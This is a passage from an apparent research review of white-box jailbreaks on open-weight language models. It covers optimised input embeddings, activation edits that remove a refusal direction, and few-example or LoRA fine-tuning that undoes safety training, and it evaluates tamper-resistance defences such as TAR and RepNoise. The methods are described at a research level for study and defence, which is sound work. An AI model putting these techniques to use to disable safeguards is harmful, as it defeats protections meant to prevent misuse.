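The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry in the gradient, so every number in every vector moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$. The researchers also tried ordinary gradient descent, a version scaled by the gradient's length, and momentum. They chose signed steps because these were the most stable.

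In the invented model with two-number embeddings and the loss $0.5 + 0.25\,[(a-2)^2 + b^2]$, the adversarial vector starts at "teapot", (1.2, 2), where the loss is 1.66. The gradient there is (−0.4, 1.0). With $\alpha = 0.1$, the signed step raises $a$ by 0.1 and lowers $b$ by 0.1, which moves the vector to (1.3, 1.9) and reduces the loss to 1.53. Ordinary gradient descent with the same $\alpha$ would have raised $a$ by only 0.04.

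After twenty steps the vector is at (2, 0), where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.5. No token in the toy vocabulary lies there, and the best GCG could have found is "kindly", with a loss of 0.75. Because the steps never shrink, a real search tends to keep moving around a minimum instead of settling on it.

### Why the search is easy

A suffix of twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 carries about 300 bits, since each token carries $\log_2 32{,}000 \approx 15$ bits. Twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers contain 81,920 numbers, or about 1.3 million bits at 16 bits per number.

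A model can't use all of this capacity. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much of it is usable. If a vector has $d$ numbers of $b$ bits each and the vocabulary has $|V|$ tokens, the number of arbitrary tokens $L$ that the vector can encode is at most

$$L \le \frac{d \, b}{\log_2 |V|}.$$

In theory, one Llama-3.1-8B input vector can hold about 3,860 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues froze the model and optimised one input vector per text until the model correctly predicted at least 99% of the text's tokens, given the ones before. The longest texts that met this threshold had 1,568 tokens. A language model can already predict much of a book's wording, so the vector only has to supply the rest, which the researchers estimate at about 4,900 bits. That is 7% of the theoretical capacity, but about fifteen times what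 a twenty-token suffix can hold.

The vectors did nearly as well on fan fiction that appeared after the model's release, so the model wasn't simply recalling books from its training data. They still reached 792 tokens on random words, which the model could hardly predict. An attacker who fits vectors to one request could therefore dictate a whole page of the model's reply, and that page would be little evidence of what the model had learned.

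Capacity alone doesn't make a search easy, since there are also $10^{90}$ possible token suffixes and searching those is hard. The main advantage of working in embedding space is probably that the attacker can take steps as small as they like. The gradient is accurate for a small step but misleading for GCG, which has to jump to a distant token. Each step also adjusts every position at once and needs only one forward and one backward pass, whereas a GCG step scores hundreds of candidates to change one token. With 81,920 adjustable numbers and a target of perhaps twenty tokens, a great many solutions are also likely to exist.

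### Results on Llama-2, Vicuna and Mistral

In the published version of their paper, Schwinn and colleagues used requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and a trained model to judge the replies. They tested the vectors twenty times during each run and counted a request as broken if any of the twenty replies was harmful. By this measure, per-request attacks succeeded on 100% of requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat, Vicuna-7B, Mistral-7B and a 70-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. On Llama-2, universal vectors trained on half of the requests succeeded on 91.6% of the other half.

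The only figures on how the number of vectors affects results on harmful requests come from an earlier preprint by Schwinn and colleagues. It used a different set of about 520 requests and a looser standard, counting any reply without a refusal phrase as a success.

| Model | Attack, and when the success counts | 1 vector | 5 vectors | 20 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | Per request, at the first affirmative reply | 53.8% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
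| Llama-2 | Per request, at any check | 89.4% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Llama-2 | Universal, unseen requests, at the last step | 90.8% | 67.3% | 79.6% |
| Vicuna | Per request, at the first affirmative reply | 93.7% | 93.3% | 93.3% |
| Vicuna | Per request, at any check | 99.4% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
| Vicuna | Universal, unseen requests, at the last step | 93.8% | 92.7% | 83.8% |
| Mistral | Per request, at the first affirmative reply | 93.1% | 97.7% | 98.1% |
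| Mistral | Per request, at any check | 100% | 100% | 99.4% |
| Mistral | Universal, unseen requests, at the last step | 98.1% | 98.1% | 98.1% |

With twenty vectors on Llama-2, the attack succeeded 68.5% of the time when optimisation stopped as soon as the model gave the target opening. The rate was 100% when the researchers kept optimising and counted an attack as successful if it worked at any check. Both figures are legitimate, but the second assumes an attacker who reads many replies and has some way of recognising a good one.

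On Llama-2, more vectors helped the per-request attack but not the universal one. A single vector did best on unseen requests, and also when only a quarter of the data was used for training (89.7%, compared with 66.9% for twenty vectors). Extra vectors seem to let the optimiser fit peculiarities of the training requests. But five vectors did worst with the larger training set and almost as well as one with the smaller, so some of these differences may be noise.

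Training for longer can also make an attack less successful. In every setting that Schwinn and colleagues tried, the universal vectors from the last step succeeded less often than those from earlier steps. When success at any check during the run counted, universal attacks on Llama-2 succeeded on between 98.5% and 100% of unseen requests, whatever the number of vectors.

Llama-2 is the most informative of the three models. The Mistral model in the paper's appendix is Mistral-7B-v0.1, a base model without safety tuning, so its high scores reveal little about breaking refusals. On Vicuna, the attack didn't significantly raise the toxicity of the replies, as scored by an automatic classifier, which suggests that Vicuna was answering many of the requests anyway. (The classifier mostly detects explicit language and often misses subtler harm.)

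The reported success rates may overstate how well the vectors work alone. According to the appendix, the researchers generated 100 tokens after the request, the vectors and the target opening, which suggests that they supplied the opening themselves when they tested for harm. If so, the success rates measure the vectors combined with a forced start to the reply. An attacker with the weights can use both, but their contributions are then hard to separate.

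### Affirmative openings and useful answers

A reply that opens affirmatively can still be wrong or useless. Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct, or whether pushing for an affirmative opening makes a model make up more information. They did measure correctness in another experiment, on a version of Llama-2 that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books.

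GPT-4 generated 55 questions with short answers, and the researchers reviewed them by hand. The original Llama-2 answered 34.5% correctly and the retrained model 3.6%. The researchers then optimised input vectors to make the model begin its response by agreeing to answer, using target openings that contained no part of the answer. With the best universal vectors, the retrained model gave the right answer to 30.9% of the questions at least once during the attack, nearly as many as the original.

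The vectors make correct answers more frequent, but much of the headline recovery comes from repeated attempts, since a question counts as recovered if the right answer appears at least once. In the preprint, among attacks that triggered the affirmative opening, the average success rate at a single step was only 9.7%. Sampling 100 answers per question from the retrained model without the vectors found the right answer for 27.8% of questions.

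Some of the answers counted as correct are also poor. When asked for the name of the three-headed dog in the first book, the attacked model gave an emoji, then more emojis for the dogs in the second and third books, and only then "Fluffy".

Stronger optimisation recovered fewer answers in this experiment. Twenty universal vectors recovered 25.5% of the answers, compared with 30.9% for one or five. The further the vectors moved from their starting point, the less fluent the text became and the fewer questions the model got right. Minimising the token-forcing loss optimises only the opening of the response, and past some point the vectors seem to improve the opening while making the rest worse.

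On harmful requests, the attack lowered the perplexity of every model's replies, which suggests that they stayed fluent. Perplexity is low when a language model can easily predict a text. Repetitive text is also easy to predict, so low perplexity is limited evidence of quality. Schwinn and colleagues saw this repetition on two specially hardened models. When they started the vectors from a row of one repeated character, the replies often repeated that character too, so the researchers switched to a different starting text.

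A universal attack can also extract text that a model has memorised, or something close to it. The researchers trained vectors on 527 pairs of neighbouring sentences from the first Harry Potter book, then asked Llama-3-8B to continue 100 other sentences. Word overlap with the real continuations rose from 0.11 to 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this gain may come from learning the book's style and character names, which would raise the overlap even if the model recalled none of the passages.

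### Changing the vectors of the request itself

Schwinn and colleagues did not change the request's own vectors because they feared that doing so would overfit and degrade the text. Several later attacks do change them. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) objects that appended vectors alter the visible prompt, and optimises the existing vectors instead. This objection matters little when the attacker is also the user, since nobody else sees the prompt. It would matter more if someone tampered with a model that other people use.

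*Embedding Poisoning* (2025) reports that small shifts in the input vectors are enough for a successful attack, with success rates of up to 96.43% across six aligned models. The effective shifts were spread over many of a vector's numbers, and words with a strong meaning, such as "steal", were especially sensitive. The paper attributes this to safety training relying on the vectors to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. A small shift could then blur the distinction while leaving the request intelligible to the model.

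The attacker may not need the gradient. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) adds random Gaussian noise to the prompt's vectors and checks the model's reply. The attack obtained unsafe responses from all six open-weight models tested, for every prompt in JailbreakBench, and the first success on a new prompt typically came within a minute. On average, a first success took up to ten times less compute than with earlier attacks.

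This resembles the surprisingly good results of random swaps in GCG++. It suggests that refusals can fail at many points around an ordinary request, but not that any particular noisy prompt is likely to succeed. An attacker can try as many noisy prompts as they want, and the Harry Potter experiment shows how much repeated tries can achieve even when the input stays the same. Measuring the effect of the noise itself would require comparing the noisy prompts with an equal number of samples from the unaltered prompt.

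Optimising the input vectors can also make a model safer. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) adjusts the input embeddings while the model is in use to suppress unsafe replies. On five models with 1 to 20 billion parameters, it removed nearly all the completions that a safety check had flagged, usually within two gradient steps. Input vectors evidently give strong control over both safe and unsafe behaviour, so a successful attack isn't evidence that safety training left a weakness specific to harmful replies.

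### Turning the vectors back into text

To use these vectors against a chatbot that accepts only text, an attacker has to convert them to tokens. Schwinn and colleagues tried the obvious method, replacing each vector with the nearest token, and found, as earlier researchers had, that the resulting text didn't work as an attack.

The toy model shows one way this can happen. Three signed steps from "teapot" bring the vector to (1.5, 1.7) and cut the loss from 1.66 to 1.29. But the nearest token is still "teapot", so rounding restores the starting text and the loss returns to 1.66. Each token has a region of vectors that round to it, and the model can respond very differently to different points in that region.

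Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed how little the nearest tokens reveal. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive, on versions of GPT-2. At the same time, they pulled the vectors towards an arbitrary text by minimising

$$\ell(p) + \gamma \cdot \mathrm{dist}(p, p_{\text{text}}),$$

where $\ell(p)$ is the loss on the task, $p_{\text{text}}$ is the embedded text, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pull. They used 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences from the web. For most tasks, the trained vectors rounded to the chosen text almost word for word, and accuracy fell by about 2% or less compared with unconstrained vectors.

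A soft prompt that classifies film reviews can therefore read like a line of computer code. Prompts that rounded to a correct description of the task lost about as much accuracy on average as those that rounded to irrelevant texts. Larger models lost less. On the film reviews, the loss from rounding to an arbitrary text fell from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 to 0.2% in the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Khashabi and colleagues suggest that deeper networks can do more with small differences in their input.

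Lester and colleagues had found a little more meaning in their vectors. The five tokens nearest to a trained vector often had similar meanings, such as "entirely", "completely" and "totally", and vectors trained on a question set with many scientific topics lay near words like "science". But the full sequences were not readable instructions. The two findings are compatible, because training may move vectors towards related words when nothing moves them elsewhere, even though they don't need to be near those words to work.

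A more successful approach is to have the attacked model translate the optimised vectors into text. Li, Wang and Mao (2025) do this in *LARGO*, then test the text as an ordinary suffix. If it fails, they embed the text and resume optimising from there. The suffixes are fluent sentences on unrelated subjects, with a perplexity of 65 on Llama-2-7B, compared with about 3,250 for GCG's.

On AdvBench, the set of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released with GCG, LARGO succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama-2-7B and 51% of requests to the 13-billion-parameter version. GCG succeeded on 39% and 20%, respectively. On JailbreakBench, LARGO reached 56% and 58%, but these figures are harder to interpret because the paper describes a sample of 200 harmful requests from a benchmark that contains 100.

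The comparison with GCG may also be biased towards LARGO. Li, Wang and Mao gave every attack the same suffix length and number of search iterations, but one iteration of LARGO includes a complete optimisation of the vectors, while one iteration of GCG normally changes a single token. This difference doesn't affect LARGO's own success rates, although those were measured by matching keywords in the replies.

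Schwinn and colleagues avoided translation by using universal vectors to stop Llama-2 from refusing, then asking it to write jailbreak prompts for requests outside the training set. With 200 attempts per request, the prompts had a success rate of 43.6%. Without the vectors, the model generally declined to write any. The vectors only make the model willing to write the prompts, and the text comes from its ordinary writing ability.

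Both methods produce text that works on Llama-2 about half the time, while the vectors themselves work almost every time. This may be because many effective vectors have no equivalent in text, or only because nobody has found a good way to search for one.

### Attacks on the inner layers

A latent-space attack intervenes after the first layer. The simplest version adds a vector $\delta$ to the activations $h$ at some layer, and the attacker can optimise $\delta$ with the same loss and the same updates as before. Another version removes whatever the activations contain along one direction. If $r$ is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new activations are

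$$h' = h - (h \cdot r)\, r.$$

With invented values $h = (2, 1)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, the product $h \cdot r$ is 2, so $h' = (0.8, -0.6)$. The new activations have no component along $r$, so later layers can no longer use information from that direction.

Editing a model's activations is a serious attack because refusal seems to depend heavily on one direction in them. *Depth Charge* cites a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that removing a single direction from the activations disables refusal, and that amplifying it makes the model refuse. An embedding-space attack would have to find input vectors that make the early layers produce the same effect. An attacker who edits the activations can produce it directly and repeat the edit at every token, including those of the reply as the model writes it.

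Prefix tuning, an earlier method that Lester and colleagues set out to simplify with prompt tuning, trains extra activations at every layer, not only at the input. It trains 0.1–1% as many parameters as the model has, compared with under 0.01% for most soft prompts. An attacker who changes activations at inner layers gains similar freedom, but must also choose which layers to change and how strongly.

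*Depth Charge* generalises from this progression that attacks become more effective as they reach deeper into the model, because safety training reaches only a limited depth. The pattern has at least one exception. Circuit breaking is a defence that disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful text. Its developers reported that even latent-space attacks had little success against it, but Schwinn and colleagues later broke two models with this defence on every request, using only input vectors and a longer optimisation. A well-optimised attack at the input can therefore beat a weaker one further in. The explanation is also uncertain, because deeper attacks give the attacker more control over the computation, which would help however deep the safety training went.

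Attackers can also recover answers from a model's inner layers. In the Harry Potter experiment, Schwinn and colleagues decoded text from the middle layers as well as the last, in case the model computed an answer but didn't output it. With one universal vector, this raised the number of questions answered from 14 to 17 (25.5% to 30.9%). The first 16 of the model's 32 layers contributed nothing. Every extra layer supplies another candidate answer, so the three additional answers may be due as much to the extra tries as to hidden knowledge.

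## Changing the weights with fine-tuning attacks

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it affects every later request, unlike adversarial text or optimised input vectors. The attacker trains the model on conversations in which it answers requests it would normally refuse. The model then also answers plain requests that weren't in the training data. For example, after training on ten answered questions about soup and bread, the model that refuses cooking questions might tell anyone who asks how to boil an egg.

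### The training objective

Suppose the attacker has $m$ examples, each with a system message $s_i$, a request $u_i$ and an answer $a_i$. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the objective as

$$\min_{\Delta\theta} \; -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p\,(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\; \theta + \Delta\theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\Delta\theta$ for the change to them. In the same notation, an attack that forces an opening $t$ solves

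$$\min_{x} \; -\log p\,(t \mid c(x);\; \theta).$$

The token-forcing attack leaves $\theta$ alone and looks for an input $x$, while fine-tuning leaves the requests alone and looks for new weights.

The target is also longer. An example answer may have hundreds of tokens, while "Sure, here" has three. Training pushes harder on the less likely tokens. If a target token has probability $p$, the push on its score (the last layer's output before conversion to a probability) is $1 - p$. In the egg example, that is 0.98 for "Sure" and 0.10 for the comma after it. The remaining tokens of the answer get many smaller pushes, which teach the model the examples' style and content. The model can also learn to give short or wrong answers if the examples do. The objective has no term that preserves the model's other abilities, so an attacker who wants a competent model has to check them separately.

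### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. A single matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has 16,777,216 of them, and the usual optimiser also stores two running averages for each. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a cheaper method, which freezes the matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices beside it. For an input $x$, the layer then computes

$$h = Wx + BAx.$$

At rank 8, $A$ is 8 by 4,096 and $B$ is 4,096 by 8. Using the formula in *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023), the number of trained values is

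$$r\,(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}}) = 8 \times (4{,}096 + 4{,}096) = 65{,}536,$$

or one 256th of the full matrix. That is fewer than the 81,920 numbers in twenty input vectors, although a model contains many such matrices. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trained values by a factor of 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three.

With LoRA, $BAx$ is always a mixture of the eight columns of $B$, so training can change the layer's output in only eight directions. That seems to be enough to remove refusals, which fits the evidence that refusal depends heavily on a single direction. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found almost no difference between full fine-tuning and LoRA, with average StrongREJECT scores of 0.82 and 0.81 across 21 models.

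The trained matrices fit in a small file that other people can download and add to their own copy of the model. The attacker can also add $BA$ to $W$ permanently, which keeps the model the same size and speed as the original.

### How few examples it took

In 2023, Qi and colleagues trained two chat models on 10, 50 or 100 harmful examples, then tested them on 330 other requests. They counted a reply as harmful only if GPT-4 gave it the highest score on a five-point scale.

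| Model | Before training | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8% | 88.8% | 87.0% | 91.8% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.3% | 50.0% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

The ten-example attack on Llama-2 updated the weights five times. To attack GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose weights are private, the researchers spent less than 20 cents on OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The models received the same system message, which told them to follow instructions, before and after training, so the message alone can't explain the rise.

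A second attack used ten conversations that contained no harmful content but trained the model to adopt an obedient persona. The researchers then invoked this persona in their test requests. The harmfulness rate reached 87.3% on GPT-3.5 Turbo and 72.1% on Llama-2. None of the moderation tools they tried flagged the training data.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) also combines training and prompting. The attacker trains the model on harmful data in which the requests resemble a prompt-style jailbreak. The paper reports near-maximum harmfulness on models from several major developers, and finds that jailbreaks that are more severe as prompts tend to be more severe as training data. A version of this attack was the strongest on 14 of the 21 models in TamperBench.

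Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2 on Alpaca, a public dataset of ordinary instructions and answers. After one pass through the data, the harmfulness rate rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another ordinary dataset, raised the rates to 23.9% and 12.1%, respectively. A company that customises a chatbot for schools could weaken its refusals without noticing.

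Larger models were no harder to attack this way. *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* (Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish, 2023) applied LoRA to the largest Llama 2 model, at the time the most capable open-weight model. Storing the frozen weights at reduced precision let the attack run on one GPU, and it cost under $200, including generating the training data. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful questions in the paper's own benchmark, and the fine-tuned model refused 5. On AdvBench, the fine-tuned model refused 5 of 520.

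Their benchmark also had 103 questions about copyright, a subject missing from the training data. Including these raised the refusal rate from 0.6% to 1.9%, which implies that the retrained model refused only about a dozen of the copyright questions and had mostly stopped refusing on that subject too. For comparison, the original Llama 2 models still refused 35–55% of AdvBench requests under a simple prompt jailbreak.

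These figures are counts of refusals, mostly detected by matching phrases, so they don't measure the quality of the answers. Lermen and colleagues withheld the retrained model, the training data and the exact method.

More recent safety training doesn't seem to have fixed this weakness. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples still causes widespread failures in models of the Llama-3.1 generation. In a smaller test by Hossain and colleagues, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93 on StrongREJECT after harmful LoRA training, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version.

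### What changes inside the model

Five updates can't teach a model much, so these attacks probably redirect abilities that it already has. In *No Two Devils Alike*, Leong, Cheng and colleagues (2024) looked for the point at which refusal breaks down. They divided a refusal into three stages: the model recognises that the request is harmful, opens with words such as "Sorry", and completes the refusal. They compared two attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, one with ten openly harmful examples and one with the ten persona examples from Qi and colleagues. Both raised the average harmfulness of replies from close to 1 to about 4.5 on a five-point scale.

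To test recognition, they measured how well a simple linear classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests using each layer's activations. For opening words, they measured how each word's score changed.

| Stage | After training on harmful examples | After training on the persona |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising harm | Separable from about layer 14, but much less so after layer 19 | Almost as separable as in the original model |
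| Opening the reply | Refusing words lose 7.0 points on average; affirmative ones gain 4.1 | Refusing words lose 3.9; affirmative ones gain 3.9 |
| Completing a refusal | Often fails | Fails more often |

These scores are exponents, so lowering a word's score by 7.0 makes it about 1,100 times less likely relative to a word whose score hasn't changed, and lowering it by 3.9 makes it about 50 times less likely. Two attacks with the same result can therefore work differently, and a defence that checks for damage to recognition could miss the persona attack entirely.

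To test the third stage, Leong and colleagues started the attacked models' replies with up to 50 tokens of a genuine refusal. The models still drifted into unsafe content about half as often as they did without one. Fine-tuning had therefore changed more than the opening words, even though most of the push on the egg model would fall on "Sure".

These results all come from one model with 7 billion parameters. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran related tests on six models from four families in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*. After an attack with a hundred harmful examples, a classifier trained on the original model's activations could still rank harmful requests above harmless ones. Its AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was between 0.75 and 0.995. But classifiers did nearly as well on base models without safety training (0.907–0.944, compared with 0.946–0.976 for their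 safety-tuned versions). The separation between harmful and harmless requests therefore seems to come from pretraining, and finding it in an attacked model is poor evidence that any safety training survived.

Lee and colleagues also copied the original model's activations into the attacked model, one layer at a time, to find where this would restore refusals. On Llama-3.1-8B, refusals returned at layer 15. The attack did not need to change the layers below that point, because it still worked when the researchers froze the lower 18 of the 32 layers. Refusals fell from 92–96% of requests to at most 1%, and the point where copied activations restored them moved up to layers 27 and 28.

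The same thing happened on the other five models. Training can evidently switch off refusals from several places in the network, which may partly explain why so few updates are needed. Freezing did help against smaller amounts of harmful data. Llama-3.1-8B still refused after training on ten harmful examples but not after twenty-five, so freezing could protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples.

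### Why harmless training erodes refusals

It is less obvious why harmless examples have this effect, because they don't explicitly train the model to stop refusing. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) describes one line of research that attributes the effect to particular examples whose gradients conflict with the weights that support safety. Another finds that refusals depend on a very small number of neurons, layers and directions, which makes them easy to disturb.

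*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a mathematical reason why fine-tuning would disturb refusals even if it starts out in an unrelated direction. For example, a toy model might have two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, with refusals depending only on $w_2$, and be trained on a harmless task with the loss $-w_1 - w_1 w_2$. From (0, 0), the first step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 leads to (0.1, 0) and leaves refusals untouched. But the gradient at the new point has a $w_2$ component, so the next two steps lead to (0.2, 0.01) and (0.301, 0.03). If the damage to refusals grows as $\lambda w_2^2$ for some large $\lambda$, even this small drift in $w_2$ matters.

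*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) describes another explanation, which is that models are elastic. On this account, each dataset influences the model's behaviour in proportion to its size. Safety data is tiny compared with the pretraining data, so any further training lets the model move back towards its earlier behaviour.

Elasticity fits the results with Alpaca and Dolly, but it doesn't easily explain why ten harmful examples did so much more damage than a complete pass over either dataset. The geometric account explains this better, because harmful examples directly change the sensitive weights from the first step. But the toy model only shows that drift can happen, and a real model could drift for several reasons at once. Harmless training resembles the persona attack in one respect, since *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior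 Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that the signal of harm remains in the activations as the refusals weaken.

### Compliant answers that are wrong

Removing refusals need not make a model less capable. Lermen and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model scored 62% on MMLU before training and 63% after, and it gained a point on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion. Wallace and colleagues also found little loss of capability when they tested gpt-oss.

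Both teams wanted a competent model, though. When Hossain and colleagues chose training settings purely to maximise the StrongREJECT score, full fine-tuning cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 59% to 18%. They therefore count only attacks that lower a model's MMLU-Pro score by at most a tenth of its original value.

General benchmarks can still miss errors in the harmful answers. *Fool's Gold* (2026) listed the critical elements a correct answer needs and checked how many an attacked 14-billion-parameter model got right. Without a special defence, the model's answers contained 51.6% of these elements. A judge that scores only compliance would count all of these answers as successes, including those too flawed to use.

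The paper also tests a defence meant to make an attacked model's hazardous answers wrong, which reduced the share of correct elements to 16.3%. Further training on accurate, harmless material left the share at about 16%, because the model replaced wrong details with omissions and vague statements. Only one model and one kind of repair were tested, so another method might recover more.

A model can also stop refusing without becoming fully compliant. When Lee and colleagues froze the lower layers, 30% of replies contained no standard refusal but were still rated safe by a safety classifier, up from 7%. Two thirds of these replies included an explicit legal or ethical warning. Counting refusal phrases would have classified all of these replies as successful attacks.

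### Claims of tamper resistance

Several teams have tried to build models that keep their safeguards under further training. RepNoise trains a model to make its activations on harmful questions resemble random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after an attacker had trained it on up to 10,000 harmful examples. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced TAR, which simulates attacks during safety training and adjusts the weights to withstand them. The paper describes TAR as the first method to prove robust in its tests, which included attacks of up to 5,000 steps.

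Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran the original attacks, with small changes, on the published models. The RepNoise code had always presented the training examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues shuffled them and ran each attack five times. In two of the three settings, the most successful run made the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one.

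TAR was mainly meant to remove hazardous biological knowledge, which its developers measured with four-option questions. They reported that two attacks left accuracy at the guessing level of 25% and that a third raised it to about 45%. Over five repetitions, the best run of each attack exceeded 60%, close to the model's accuracy before TAR. The best run matters because an attacker with the weights can repeat the training and keep whichever result is best. The original figures lay within the range of the new runs, so the developers hadn't misreported anything, but they had drawn a broad conclusion from single runs of an attack whose results vary.

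Both defences also did worse when the researchers replaced the developers' custom training code with a widely used standard program. TAR's own paper had already reported that switching from full fine-tuning to LoRA largely broke the defence, although it didn't stress this in its headline claims. Recovering knowledge from an early version of TAR took no training. Putting the test questions in the model's normal chat template and reading its full replies raised accuracy from 25% to over 45%, because the original test format had hidden knowledge the model still had.

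Qi and colleagues also found that the first updates in the failed attacks were extremely large and probably broke the model, which likely explains why TAR appeared strong. A training schedule that started with smaller updates avoided this and reliably recovered the knowledge. The defence may therefore have made one way of training unstable without making the knowledge much harder to recover.

TAR also damaged the model. A later version no longer had the chat-template problem, but often answered harmless biology questions with nonsense. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 4.8%, compared with 74.4% before TAR. A defence can look resistant to misuse partly because the model has become bad at answering questions in general.

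The study covered only two methods, but later work has extended the finding. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested six defences on four models and varied only how long the attacker trained. In all 72 runs, the model ended more harmful than it began, by an average of 0.372 on the StrongREJECT scale. In the most aggressive setting on Llama-3.1-8B, the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, while the undefended one scored 0.528.

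The 72 increases varied in size, and the smallest was only 0.022. One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness of Zephyr-7B below 0.07 throughout, although the defended model began with much lower capability than the original (0.425 against 0.664). VAA failed on Qwen3-8B, but the attack also reduced the model's capability from 0.455 to 0.255, roughly the score from guessing on four-option questions, so an attacker would have little use for it. Each run used a single random seed, and VAA might also fail on Zephyr-7B with a different seed or a longer attack.

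Defences against fine-tuning may also leave models open to other white-box attacks. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning* tested two methods that need no training: removing a refusal direction from the model, and writing the start of its reply. Success rates rose from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, depending on the defence and benchmark. Resistance to further training therefore protects a model less broadly than the term "tamper-resistant" implies.

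A different approach is to filter hazardous knowledge out of the pretraining data, which *Deep Ignorance* (2025) argues gives more lasting protection. An attacker would then have to teach the model the missing material, which takes much more work than getting it to use what it already knows. But *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that the 10,000 steps of fine-tuning in that paper's tests cost only about $200. The models were small, and the post's author knew of no rigorous study of how the number of steps needed grows with model size.

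## Experiments that ran several kinds of attack on the same models

Most success rates for adversarial text, input vectors and fine-tuning come from separate papers with different models, requests and judges, so comparing them can't show which kind of attack is strongest. A few studies have run several kinds of attack on the same models. Their results mostly show that the best attacks on a model's internals beat searches for adversarial text, but they conflict on whether optimised input vectors work better than fine-tuning.

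### Input vectors against fine-tuning on Llama-2

Schwinn and colleagues compared their embedding-space attack with fine-tuning because both need far less computation than GCG and similar text searches. They used Llama-2-7B-Chat and trained one universal set of vectors on 130 harmful requests, a quarter of their dataset. For the fine-tuning attack, they applied LoRA to a compressed copy of the model and made 50 updates using 100 examples. They tested both attacks on the remaining 390 or so requests and counted a reply as a success if it contained no refusal phrase.

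Fine-tuning succeeded on 88.8% of requests. The vectors matched this after 30 iterations and reached 93.6% after 90, succeeding on about 19 more requests than fine-tuning. They also needed less memory, although the paper's figure of "25%" could mean either a quarter of the memory or a quarter less. To use the vectors, the attacker doesn't need any examples of harmful answers, only affirmative openings.

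The universal vectors' lead over fine-tuning depends on when the attack stops. At the end of a full run, vectors trained on the same share of the data succeeded on 89.7% of unseen requests with one vector and 89.0% with five, roughly the same as fine-tuning's 88.8%. With twenty vectors, the rate was only 66.9%. The paper reports only one fine-tuning recipe, so a better one might have scored higher.

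An iteration also means different things for the two attacks. Each fine-tuning update used ten examples per GPU, so 50 updates on a single GPU would process 500 examples. The universal embedding attack averages its loss over all the training requests. If each iteration covers all 130, the attack needed 3,900 request evaluations to match fine-tuning and 11,700 to reach 93.6%. It may therefore have taken fewer iterations but more computation.

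The researchers may also have helped the vectors by supplying the affirmative opening of the model's reply. If the fine-tuned model had to start its own replies, its task was harder.

### Eleven attacks on models with unlearned biology

Che and colleagues tested a wider range of attacks, mainly on models that had undergone unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge and leave the rest intact. They used eight unlearning methods to suppress knowledge of hazardous biology in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight versions of the model from each method. They also tested a published model defended with TAR, for a total of 65 models. They measured the suppressed knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on which the original model scored 70% and guessing gives 25%.

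Five of the eleven attacks changed only the text: GCG, AutoPrompt, BEAST (a search without gradients), a version of PAIR, and a prompt written by hand. The other six tampered with the model. Two optimised vectors at the input or at an inner layer, one pruned 15% of the weights, and three fine-tuned the model. Of the fine-tuning attacks, one was benign and used unrelated text, while the other two, LoRA and full fine-tuning, used biology papers.

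To compare the unlearning methods, the researchers weighed the knowledge removed against the damage to the model's other abilities:

$$S = \frac{(W_0 - W) - (U_0 - U)}{W_0 - 0.25}.$$

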